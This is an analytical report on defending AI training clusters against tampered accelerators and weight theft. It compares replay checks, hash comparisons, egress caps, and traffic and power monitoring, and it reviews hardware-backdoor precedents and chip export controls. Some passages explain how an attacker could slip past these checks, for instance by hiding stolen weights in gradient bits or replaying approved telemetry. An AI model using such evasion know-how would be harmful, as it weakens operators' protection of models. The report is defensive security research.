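With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the machines rerun less than 6% of the training. The method identifies the machine at fault as long as the other is honest. An AI company could use an isolated CPU server as the trusted computer, although that server could never train the model itself. A cryptographic proof would remove the need for a second machine, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation it proves.

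Much of this research assumes the company training the model is the suspect. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, for example, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want governments and auditors to be able to verify what a developer trained. A company checking its own chips has an easier task because it already has the code, data and weights.

### Replaying a sample of steps

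Repeating a whole training run would double its cost, so an operator would replay a random sample of steps on other hardware. If the operator replays 1% of the steps and an attacker has corrupted 300, the chance of replaying at least one corrupted step is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance of detection is lower if the errors are small enough to be mistaken for rounding.

| Corrupted steps | Chance of detection if replay recognises every error | If it recognises half |
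|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 26% | 14% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Replay therefore works best against attacks that need thousands of steps, and would probably miss one that changes the weights in a single step. A single-step attack is most useful near the end of training, when later updates are less likely to erase it. An operator could replay all of the last 10,000 steps to catch it, which would add about another 1% to the compute for a run of a million steps.

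For Llama 3 405B, a second system with the capacity of about 164 H100s could replay a 1% sample of training steps without falling behind. It would need the training state from just before each replayed step. If the optimizer's running averages take four bytes each, that state would amount to roughly 4 TB for every ten minutes of training.

The operator must keep secret which steps it will replay, because a compromised chip could compute correctly during those steps. Copying the state might reveal them, so the operator should make more copies than it needs and choose later which ones to replay from. The second system should also load its training text directly from trusted storage, in case the suspect server has altered its own copy of the text.

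The second system should use chips from another maker. Napolean and colleagues acknowledge that recalculating on the same device will miss a permanent fault that affects both calculations identically. Recalculating on a second chip of the same design will likewise miss a Trojan in that design. Two makers may still depend on the same suppliers, and O’Gara and colleagues point out that chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few companies, notably TSMC. But to escape detection, a dishonest foundry would have to make two different designs produce the same wrong number.

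Chips from different makers round differently, however, so the operator again needs a tolerance. Meta accepts a 0.3% difference in loss between AMD and NVIDIA chips, which is far too coarse to reveal a subtle attack. An operator could replay some of the sampled steps on chips of the same model, requiring an exact match, and the rest on another maker's chips, allowing a tolerance. The same-model replays would expose even tiny errors if they came from a few altered chips. The replays on the other maker's chips would expose larger errors from a flaw in every chip of the original model, but small errors from such a flaw could still pass both checks.

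Google repeats steps whose measurements look suspicious. This is an efficient way to find defective chips, but a careful attacker would keep the measurements looking normal. Repeating a random sample of steps avoids this weakness.

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, has a similar problem. The company training a model saves its weights along the way, and a verifier reruns the segments in which the weights changed most. The verifier is therefore unlikely to rerun segments in which an attacker made only small changes. It also accepts any result within a tolerance, and later researchers showed that a dishonest trainer could use that tolerance to forge a convincing record.

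Storage is another problem. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that, to achieve a low error rate, this method would need to save GPT-2's weights (2.78 GB) at every step. Saving Llama 3 405B's 810 GB of weights at each of a million steps would take 810 million GB. A later variant tests whether the model has temporarily memorised the text it was just trained on, but models may not always memorise it.

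### Comparing copies of the model

In Llama 3's layout, 128 groups of accelerators should have identical weights after every update. An operator can check this with little overhead by hashing each chip's slice of the weights and confirming that the hashes match for all 128 chips in the same position across the groups. Rounding doesn't cause mismatches, because the chips receive copies of the same finished weights.

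Arun and colleagues report that a desktop-class processor took around 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of a model with eight billion weights, about 96 GB. At that speed, hashing one chip's 6.3 GB slice would take about a second. This would noticeably lengthen a six-second training step, but the delay would be negligible if the operator hashed the slice only once every hundred steps. The host should compute the hash, not the suspect chip, but it may still have to rely on the chip to supply the real contents of memory.

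This comparison finds a chip whose weights differ from those on the other chips, for example because a bit flipped in its memory. It can't find an error that has already spread to all the groups, such as a false gradient that was included in the average.

To catch false gradients, Ma and colleagues suggest adding a "shadow" group, which repeats the work of a different group at each step and compares the results. For Llama 3, this would mean 129 groups instead of 128, or 0.8% more accelerators. If one compromised group sent false gradients in 300 steps and the shadow group picked groups at random, the shadow would have about a 90% chance of repeating at least one of those false calculations. That is close to what replaying 1% of whole steps achieves, without copying terabytes of training state. But the shadow group can't detect tampering that happens after the groups have calculated their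 gradients.

| What the compromised chip does | Checksum | Hash comparison | Shadow group | Replay of whole steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a large error in a product | Usually caught | Missed | Caught if sampled | Caught if sampled |
| Makes an error smaller than the tolerance | Missed | Missed | Only if results match exactly | Only if results match exactly |
| Falsifies the running total of gradients | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if sampled |
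| Sends the same false weights to every group | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if sampled |
| Uses different weights from its counterparts | Missed | Caught | Caught if sampled | Caught if sampled |
| Copies weights or data | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The checksum column applies when an uncompromised machine runs the check. The replay column, except in the second row, applies when the tampering is large enough to exceed any tolerance.

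### Replacing the average

An operator can also limit the harm from a false gradient without identifying it. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that discounts outliers. In the earlier example, three honest groups sent 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and a dishonest one sent −1.3, which reversed the sign of the average. The median is 0.15, so using it would still move the weight in the right direction. Discarding the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest also gives 0.15. Blanchard and colleagues proposed another rule, Krum, which keeps only the gradient closest to its neighbours.

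These rules discard information. If honest gradients follow a bell curve, the median of many of them has about 57% more variance than their average, so a company would need about 57% more text per step to get an equally precise result. With 128 groups, Krum would discard the work of 127. Discarding only the highest and lowest values loses little information but protects against only one or two dishonest groups. Any of these rules could also discount an honest group whose gradients are unusual because it received text in a rare language.

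They also need separate gradients from every group, whereas a ring all-reduce passes on only running totals. In Llama 3's layout, each chip could collect the 128 gradients for the 25 million weights that it updates. It would receive no more data than in a ring, but the messages would have to cross the whole cluster instead of passing between neighbours. Storing the gradients until all had arrived would take about 6.3 GB of the H100's 80 GB of memory. If the chip applying the rule was compromised, it could skip the rule and send out false weights.

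Robust rules work best against extreme values. Let σ again be the typical difference between one group's gradient and the average. One compromised group among 128 can shift the median by only about σ/100, no matter how extreme a value it sends. But the small push described earlier, which adds σ to one group's gradient, shifts a plain average by even less, σ/128. The median would stop one chip from ruining a training step, but would do little to stop it from pushing the weights slightly in the same direction for thousands of steps.

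## What would monitoring of traffic, power and telemetry reveal?

To guard against theft, an operator has to limit or monitor what leaves the cluster, because rechecking a chip's arithmetic can't reveal theft. Limits are more dependable than monitoring because they work even if nobody notices the attack.

### Limiting how much data can leave

Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Only systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train or run the model, would be inside. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and hardware at its boundary would limit how fast data can leave. Data too large to send under that limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

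The draft doesn't set the cap, but we can estimate it roughly from Llama 3 405B. If a thief could compress the model to 58 GB, sending it under a cap of about 15 kbit/s would take a year. At 17 bits per token, the same cap would still let out about 75 million tokens of text a day, which is plenty for researchers reading results.

The design assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and Thiergart and colleagues say that companies need other controls where this isn't true. A company with many customers is one such case. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. Sending its answers would take at least 7 Gbit/s, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could send the uncompressed weights of Llama 3 405B in 16 minutes.

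A company can reduce its outgoing data by removing a model's reasoning from its answers or sending out summaries of results. The draft also suggests that a strong model inside the enclave could send out only the plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside would carry out.

A network cap doesn't limit data sent by radio, power lines or other unofficial routes. The draft therefore requires radio shielding and filtered power for the protected rooms, and bans wireless devices. It leaves open how strong the shielding around individual racks should be.

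### The cost to training at several sites

A bandwidth cap that stops weight theft also stops chips at different sites from training one model together, because gradients take up about as much space as the weights. The text that goes into and out of a model is small, so it can still pass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using this effect deliberately, to let a data centre run models but not train large ones.

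Exchanging Llama 3 405B's 810 GB of gradients in every six-second step would require more than 1,000 Gbit/s. At 15 kbit/s, one exchange would take about 14 years.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may make training across sites infeasible. They mention one speculative alternative, in which several sites do reinforcement learning (training a model on feedback about its own attempts) and exchange gradients once a day on physical media. This would be a very different way to train, since Meta's cluster exchanged gradients roughly 14,000 times a day. Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be secure enough to relax the rule.

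### What network taps can see

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, so a compromised accelerator can't edit the record. Cankaya and colleagues propose taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. An auditor would receive a hash of the traffic and could later demand the original data. The device would also overwrite spare fields in message headers and send messages on a fixed schedule, to keep hidden data out of the headers and the timing. They haven't yet tested the design in hardware. It is meant for treaties, where the auditor distrusts the data centre's owner. A company watching its own cluster could record the traffic itself.

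Taps inside the cluster are harder to install. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), tapping a chip's connections to its HBM or to neighbouring chips would be very difficult. Tapping network cards and switches is easier but reveals less. In Meta's cluster, such taps would have missed all the NVLink traffic between the eight GPUs in each server.

Training traffic is unusually regular, because the chips repeat the same exchanges at every step. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes what engineers learned from two years of running this network equipment in large clusters. The switches spread traffic evenly over their links, so an uneven link indicates a fault. Slow servers are also detectable, because their sending rate fluctuates, while healthy servers either send at full speed or wait. In one case, the engineers traced brief dips in traffic to a background program that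 was taking resources from the training run. Malicious firmware that compressed stolen weights might cause similar dips, though the engineers were looking for faults rather than attacks.

A leak of 1 Mbit/s would use 0.00025% of a 400 Gbit/s link, so it would hardly change the volume of traffic. The destination is a better clue. Each chip in a layout like Meta's exchanges data with a fixed set of partners, so even a small message to any other address would be suspicious. A careful attacker would instead hide the data in messages that the chip already sends, for example in the least significant bits of its gradients, and extract it on another compromised machine.

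Encryption makes such hiding easier. The draft standard requires encryption between chips, so an operator tapping the link would see only addresses, sizes and times. The operator could store the keys and decrypt the recorded traffic later, as Cankaya and colleagues suggest for encrypted links. Even then, the operator could distinguish a few altered bits in a gradient from rounding only by replaying the step exactly.

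### Readings from the suspect chip

GPUs report their own power use, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings, taken once a second, to tell training from other work on nine types of NVIDIA GPU. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time and mistook 3.06% of the other work for training. On the hardest disguised workloads, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

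Those results hold only if nobody can alter the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that a dishonest operator could replay readings from an approved job while running another. Malicious firmware on an accelerator could deceive an honest operator in the same way.

A GPU can look idle in accurate power readings while data is being stolen from it. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes a test on an NVIDIA L40S in which a program copied data from the GPU's memory to the host without using the GPU's cores. During the copying, the GPU drew less power than when idle. The researchers could detect the copying only by combining the power readings with the GPU's own count of outgoing data, which a compromised GPU could report as zero. In the test, outgoing data averaged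 603 KB a second. At that rate, one chip's slice of Llama 3 405B would reach the host in about three hours.

General-purpose anomaly detectors have done less well. *eACGM* (2025) reports 65% accuracy for hardware anomalies and 85% for network anomalies in tests that deliberately overloaded GPUs and disrupted the network. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes adding monitoring circuits to the GPU. The design detected two known attacks, including one that made a neural network skip a layer, and would increase power use by an estimated 0.3%. But an attacker at the foundry could alter the monitoring circuits too.

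### Measuring power from outside the chip

A probe clamped around a GPU's power cable can measure power draw without relying on anything the chip reports. Gargiulo and Kulp used one on an H200 to distinguish between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the weight update at the end of each step, when the GPU waits on its memory and draws less power.

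The operator of a training cluster already knows that the chips are training and wants to know whether they are doing anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method closer to this need. Software compares the current an H200 draws with recordings made during permitted work and flags anything that looks different. In the test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

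However, the permitted activity in that test was running a small model or sitting idle, and the hidden activity was training, which uses a lot of power. The result doesn't show that a probe would notice theft during a training run. A Trojan that alters an occasional number would probably have far too small an effect to detect.

The method also needs a clean recording of normal work. When Kimpson added 18 short recordings of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms. If a chip was already copying weights when the operator made the reference recording, the monitor could treat copying as normal. This would not help a Trojan that activated later. When the reference recordings came from one session, the monitor also flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

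Power use gives only a loose limit on how much hidden computation a chip could do, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this on A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, a power recording couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the GPU's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format. Under the strictest conditions, which included rerunning the declared work, it fell to 5.9%. An AI company can rerun its own work, so it could get closer to the lower figure than a treaty inspector who has only a power meter.

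Meters for a whole building are cheaper but can't single out a chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the repeated pattern that training produces, in which power rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange gradients. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. But one chip among 100,000 would account for only about 0.001% of the accelerators' power, so a change in its power use would be lost in the total.

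Electromagnetic monitoring is also harder in a cluster than in the laboratory. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies that used emissions to detect unexpected programs on small embedded devices and secret cryptocurrency mining on GPUs. In a crowded rack, a sensor would also pick up emissions from neighbouring chips. Spies can use the same signals, so the sensors and their recordings belong inside the shielding.

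### Checking a model's answers for hidden weights

For servers that run a finished model, Rinberg and colleagues propose a more precise test, which replays the servers' answers on a trusted server. A model chooses each token partly at random, but software generates the randomness from a number called a seed. With the same seed, the trusted server should choose nearly all the same tokens, though rounding differences can change the result when a choice is close.

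With this test in place, the time needed to steal a model depends on how much traffic the servers handle. The test still allows about 0.1 bits per token to leak, and Cankaya and colleagues apply that rate to their cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If the attacker controlled every answer at full load, the leak would reach 40 Mbit/s, enough to steal a 1 TB model in less than three days. Rinberg and colleagues estimate 200 days or more for a smaller service. Making the servers' results exactly reproducible would remove most of the rounding differences that can hide a leak.

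Rinberg and colleagues give a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, although their abstract prints it as 0.01, which would be 1%. Even at 0.01%, false alarms accumulate over millions of tokens. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised an alarm at the first token that this kind of test classified as dangerous, nearly every honest stream of 250 responses triggered a false alarm.

Their October 2026 method keeps a running score instead. The score starts at 1, rises after a response with a suspicious mismatch and falls after one without. The method raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. They set the size of each rise and fall so that honest traffic doesn't push the score up on average, so the chance that honest traffic ever triggers an alarm is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. They allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring honest traffic, which brings the chance of any false alarm to at most 1%, however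 long the monitoring lasts. This limit holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to set up the monitor.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed thefts. On four models, the monitor typically took 6 to 14 responses to catch attackers who didn't know the seed, but attackers who knew the seed could still escape detection by leaking very slowly. The method can't help a cluster that only runs training.

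### False alarms across 100,000 chips

A detector that works well on one chip can be useless on a large cluster, because if each chip causes r false alarms a day, N chips cause N × r.

| False alarms from one chip | False alarms from 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| One every 8.8 hours | About 270,000 a day |
| One a month | About 3,300 a day |
| One a year | About 270 a day |
| One every 1,900 years | One a week |

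The first row uses the false-alarm rate from Kimpson's test, which is based on a single false alarm. The true rate could be much higher or lower, but no plausible correction would make the number of false alarms manageable at this scale.

Real attacks would be hard to find among the false alarms. Suppose ten chips in a 100,000-chip cluster are compromised, and a detector catches all ten within a day but also flags one in a thousand uncompromised chips. It would flag about 110 chips that day, and about 100 of them would be uncompromised. Ordinary hardware failures would make attacks even harder to identify. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's Llama 3 run. At that rate, a cluster of this size would have 48 failures a day.

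Requiring two different detectors to agree would reduce false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 chips a day and their errors are unrelated, about ten uncompromised chips a day will set off both, compared with a thousand for either alone. However, a failing chip might well set off both. A running score like that of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues would help more, if someone could build one for power or traffic. If it limited each chip's lifetime chance of a false alarm to 1%, the 100,000 chips would produce at most about 1,000 false alarms over their lifetimes, rather than 1,000 a day.

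The number of alarms an operator can handle also depends on the response each one requires. For suspected arithmetic errors, the operator can automatically replay the chip's recent work elsewhere, which takes little staff time. For suspected theft, the operator would have to take the chip out of service or search the recorded traffic, and could do that for only a few chips a day.

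## Has this happened, and how likely is it?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an attacker planting a backdoor in an accelerator in an AI training cluster. For its 2024 study, RAND looked for real examples of each attack method it listed. It names GPU hardware as a possible target for tampering, but its examples under that heading all concern software, such as a malicious package in a test version of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. Hobbyists and researchers developed the known firmware bypasses and memory attacks on GPUs.

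### What the lack of a public case is worth

How reassuring this is depends on how likely a real attack would be to become public. Suppose someone starts out believing there is a 20% chance that attackers have compromised ten clusters through their accelerators, and an 80% chance that they have compromised none. If each attack has a probability d of becoming public, the chance that all ten stay hidden is (1 − d)¹⁰. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the ten attacks happened, given that nobody has reported one, is

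0.2 × (1 − d)¹⁰ ÷ [0.2 × (1 − d)¹⁰ + 0.8].

| Chance that one attack becomes public | Chance that all ten stay hidden | Belief after hearing of none (20% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 60% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 18% |

The starting figures are arbitrary, but the lower rows are probably more realistic, because someone has to notice the attack, recognise it as tampering and then publish it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. AI companies may also keep quiet. IAPS points out that most of them have no duty to report incidents, and that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged the attacker had no link to a foreign government.

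The lack of reported cases is weak evidence against a few altered cards in one company's cluster. It is better evidence against a backdoor in every chip of a popular design, because thousands of customers would have had a chance to find it.

Backdoors in other equipment have stayed hidden for a long time. RAND cites TETRA, a radio encryption standard that police forces use around the world. Its export version had a deliberate weakness since 1995, which became public only in 2023. Long-standing suspicions can also be wrong. For years, some cryptographers suspected that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had chosen the numbers behind certain encryption standards so that it could break them. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic traced the numbers to an ordinary random number generator, which makes a backdoor much less plausible.

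### The nearest precedents

The best-documented precedent involves network equipment. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from 2010. It describes staff intercepting shipments of servers and routers going to foreign targets, installing implants and sending the equipment on. A photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box. According to the document, one implant took several months to connect to the agency. Cisco later offered to ship equipment for sensitive customers to unrelated addresses, so that an interceptor wouldn't know which box to open.

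An attacker could intercept a crate of accelerators in the same way. But a compromised accelerator could send data to the attacker only through other machines, whereas a router normally handles outside traffic.

States have also taken over a manufacturer. RAND lists Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. This gave them access to secret messages from dozens of countries for decades. Customers could not have discovered the operation by checking on arrival that a machine matched what the manufacturer had built.

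The best-known allegation of tampering with server hardware is disputed. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The chips supposedly worked through the management controller. Bloomberg cited 17 mostly anonymous sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware.

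Bloomberg published another article on the subject in February 2021, citing more than 50 sources, a few of them named. It reported that in 2010 the Pentagon had found Supermicro servers sending data to China because of code hidden in their start-up chips. Supermicro again rejected the account. Bloomberg didn't provide an altered board or a copy of the code for outsiders to examine with either article. Testing a sample of boards can't rule out a handful of altered ones, but the 2018 story described implants at many companies, and the lack of any physical evidence after eight years counts heavily against it.

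The technique is feasible, even though the story is in doubt. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins used about $200 of equipment to solder a $2 chip inside a Cisco firewall, then used the chip to create an administrator account.

Reuters reported the case closest to AI hardware in August 2025. According to its sources, US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of servers with NVIDIA and AMD chips to find out whether the servers were being diverted to China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. If the report is right, a government has already added devices to AI servers in transit without the buyers' knowledge. The trackers reportedly disclosed only the servers' location, and nothing suggests they accessed the accelerators' data.

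| Case | Public evidence | Similarity to a compromised accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| NSA interception of routers and servers | Leaked internal document and photograph | Same method, different equipment |
| Crypto AG | Intelligence agencies' own history, later leaked | Compromised manufacturer, different equipment |
| Supermicro, 2018 report | Mostly anonymous sources, firm denials, no altered board | Server boards and management controllers |
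| Supermicro, 2021 report | More sources, further denials, no code published | Server firmware |
| Trackers in AI shipments | Anonymous sources | AI servers, but only to report location |

### NVIDIA, China and the fear of a built-in backdoor

A vendor could also build in a means of remote control openly or at a government's request. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a slower accelerator NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features in exported chips, but published no technical evidence that the H20 had any.

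In a denial quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), NVIDIA said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. NVIDIA argued that either feature would give hackers a way in.

China had a reason to ask, because US senators had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require location verification on advanced chips. Congress was still considering the bill in late November 2026.

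On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it will require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets them prove the identity and location of their chips to US export inspectors. The announcement gives no start date. The tool dates from 2025 and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* describes it as largely optional before the announcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that NVIDIA has moved away from its earlier opposition to tighter controls.

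### Does a location check create a new way in?

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses server readings and communication delays. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a trusted server receives a reply one millisecond after sending a request, whatever replied is at most 100 km away. Extra delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer.

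The chip also has to sign its reply to prove which chip sent it. An attacker who had extracted the chip's identity key could leave a small device holding the key at the approved site and move the chip elsewhere.

*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such location checks at about 20 miles at best. That can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, and the checks don't show who is using a chip. The article also says the attestation behind the tool works only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

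Supporters can argue that a location check only has to establish where a chip is, so it doesn't need permission to read the weights, change a calculation or switch the chip off. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the tool is open source, so customers can look for hidden functions in the published code. NVIDIA can also already sign firmware that every card accepts, so a customer who fears that it would abuse a location check has more reason to fear its firmware updates.

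Critics can answer that the check still needs software on the customer's machines to gather readings and send them outside. An attacker who hijacked that software, or its updates, might run code on the host. The readings can also reveal what the machines are doing, since Rahman and Tajdari could distinguish training from other work using similar ones. Once the reporting system exists, a government could also press NVIDIA to add remote shutdown. If NVIDIA promised not to add it, a foreign customer couldn't easily verify that promise, because NVIDIA publishes little of its firmware.

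| Feature | What an attacker who took it over could do |
|---|---|
| Signed location reply | Find out or falsify where the chip is |
| Monitoring software on the host | Learn how busy the chips are, and perhaps run code on the host |
| Kill switch | Stop a training run, or many customers' runs at once |
| Remote access to the chip | Read weights or change results |

The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different features. NVIDIA's 2025 denial concerned kill switches and backdoors. A tool that reports location is neither, so the denial and the new requirement don't necessarily conflict. A signed reply alone adds little risk. The monitoring software adds more, though no more than other administrative software with the same permissions. NVIDIA argues convincingly that a kill switch would be a serious new target for saboteurs.

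The most protected clusters would have trouble using the tool because it sends readings to NVIDIA over an outside connection, which the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues forbids. Inspectors could visit instead. NVIDIA says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

A location check does little to reveal tampering. An altered chip in the right building would pass, and a chip in a shipping crate has no power, so it can't respond to the check.

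### Smuggled and resold chips

Export controls have created a black market in accelerators, which Gamers Nexus has documented in a film and a timeline of smuggling reports. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) that Huang now believes computers with NVIDIA chips are being smuggled.

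Smuggled servers pass through brokers and shell companies, and some handlers open the cases. One of Reuters' sources described images of resellers removing trackers. Someone who can remove a tracker without damaging the server could also add a component or replace a card. The final buyer can hardly ask NVIDIA to check a suspicious board against its records.

The risk falls mainly on buyers of smuggled accelerators, including Chinese AI companies. It would reach a Western laboratory only if the laboratory bought the cards resold or rented from a provider that had bought them. There is no public evidence that smugglers have planted backdoors, and they have a commercial reason to deliver working hardware. But an intelligence agency that knew a target was buying smuggled cards would find it easier to pose as a seller than to infiltrate an authorised distributor.

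### How RAND rates attacks through the supply chain

RAND asked experts to rate the feasibility of 38 ways of stealing weights from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of its five classes of attacker. A rating roughly reflects the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, so a compromised accelerator that captured one slice of a model would count.

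RAND puts GPUs in a category with other equipment and services that a company uses, including printers, security keys and chat software, so none of the ratings is for a tampered accelerator alone. A high rating for the category could reflect how easy it is to compromise the chat software.

RAND's recommended defences give a better idea of which attackers it has in mind. As a rule, it introduced each defence at the lowest security level whose matching attackers could feasibly carry out the attack, but it also adjusted the levels after consulting experts. The table combines those defences with the judgements Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected for their 2026 report on protecting research ideas.

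| Attacker | Tampering with hardware in the supply chain | Recruiting, pressuring or deceiving staff |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2: amateurs and lone professionals | Substantially harder than for the other classes | Highly feasible |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Feasible enough for RAND to recommend careful choice of hardware suppliers | Highly feasible |
| OC4: leading state groups, routine operations | Feasible enough for RAND to recommend auditing the code in hardware | Highly feasible |
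| OC5: most capable states, top priorities | At least as feasible as for OC4 | Highly feasible |

The last column covers research ideas, which an employee can give away in conversation. Nobody can memorise a model's weights, so a recruited employee would need to copy them onto a device or send them out.

The entries for hardware are also less certain than those for ordinary hacking. RAND's experts largely agreed about software attacks and stolen passwords, but their views on supply-chain attacks varied widely. Some of this variation may be because people with direct knowledge of such operations often can't discuss them.

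The ratings describe a single operation, but a state can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. The attempts would not be fully independent, because a company that discovered one would start looking for others.

### Cheaper ways to steal a model

The known leaks of leading models did not involve altered hardware. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's first LLaMA model spread online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. In both cases, someone with permission to use the weights appears to have passed them on.

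Attackers also have other low-cost routes that require no knowledge of chip design. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the computer it is plugged into. RAND also notes that more than 11% of over 20,000 reported US data breaches involved an organisation accidentally disclosing its own information. In the 2013 theft of data on 110 million customers of the American retailer Target, the attackers got in with network credentials stolen from a heating and air-conditioning contractor.

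An attacker who gets in this way can often reach the saved checkpoint, which contains the whole model. One compromised accelerator in Llama 3 405B's layout would hold less than 1% of the model, so for most thieves, altering an accelerator takes more work and yields less. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

IAPS does not dispute that these routes are easier. It argues that the most urgent gaps in data-centre security are those that are specific to AI hardware, that only a state could exploit, and that several vendors share responsibility for. Companies already know how to manage passwords and can buy products that help, but no single company is responsible for an accelerator from design to installation. IAPS adds that companies underinvest in security because some of the harm from a breach, such as damage to national security, falls on others.

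IAPS's argument also depends on timing. An operator can change its password rules in a week, but it can't redesign a chip or easily refit a finished building. Capital spending by the largest US data-centre operators rose by 40% between 2022 and 2024, and many new sites will be outside the West. The hardware chosen for these sites will limit their security for years.

Both arguments can be right, because defending against a likely attack is not always the best use of additional security spending. A company with weak access controls should fix those first, since a thief would have no reason to tamper with its chips. The case for spending on hardware security is strongest for companies that already have good defenses against insiders and ordinary intrusions, and for governments, which can pay for research that benefits every chip buyer.

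### When hardware would become attractive

Compromising hardware becomes more attractive as a company closes the easier routes. If only a few vetted employees can access the weights, and only through software that prevents copying, an attacker gains less by recruiting one of them. But the accelerators still have to process the weights unencrypted.

Reusing an attack also makes it cheaper per target. Suppose a state spends $50 million on hidden firmware for a popular accelerator, and $1 million on getting it into each target. Using it once would cost $51 million, far above the $10 million that RAND allows for a routine state operation. Using it against ten targets would cost $6 million each. RAND similarly says that states build up tools and access over years, so the next operation costs them much less. But each use increases the risk of discovery, after which a firmware update might disable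 the attack everywhere.

Stronger defences would also change what attackers use compromised chips for. A strict egress limit makes stealing a whole model slow, but it does much less to stop the theft of an encryption key and nothing to stop sabotage. A state that could no longer steal a rival's model might instead try to delay it through sabotage.

A state has a reason to prepare hardware access early, even while stealing a password would still be enough. The chips a company installs this year may train its models for several years, and outsiders cannot be sure how well the company will guard its passwords and staff later in that period. If the state waits until these easier routes have closed, the hardware it wants to alter may already be installed in a guarded facility.
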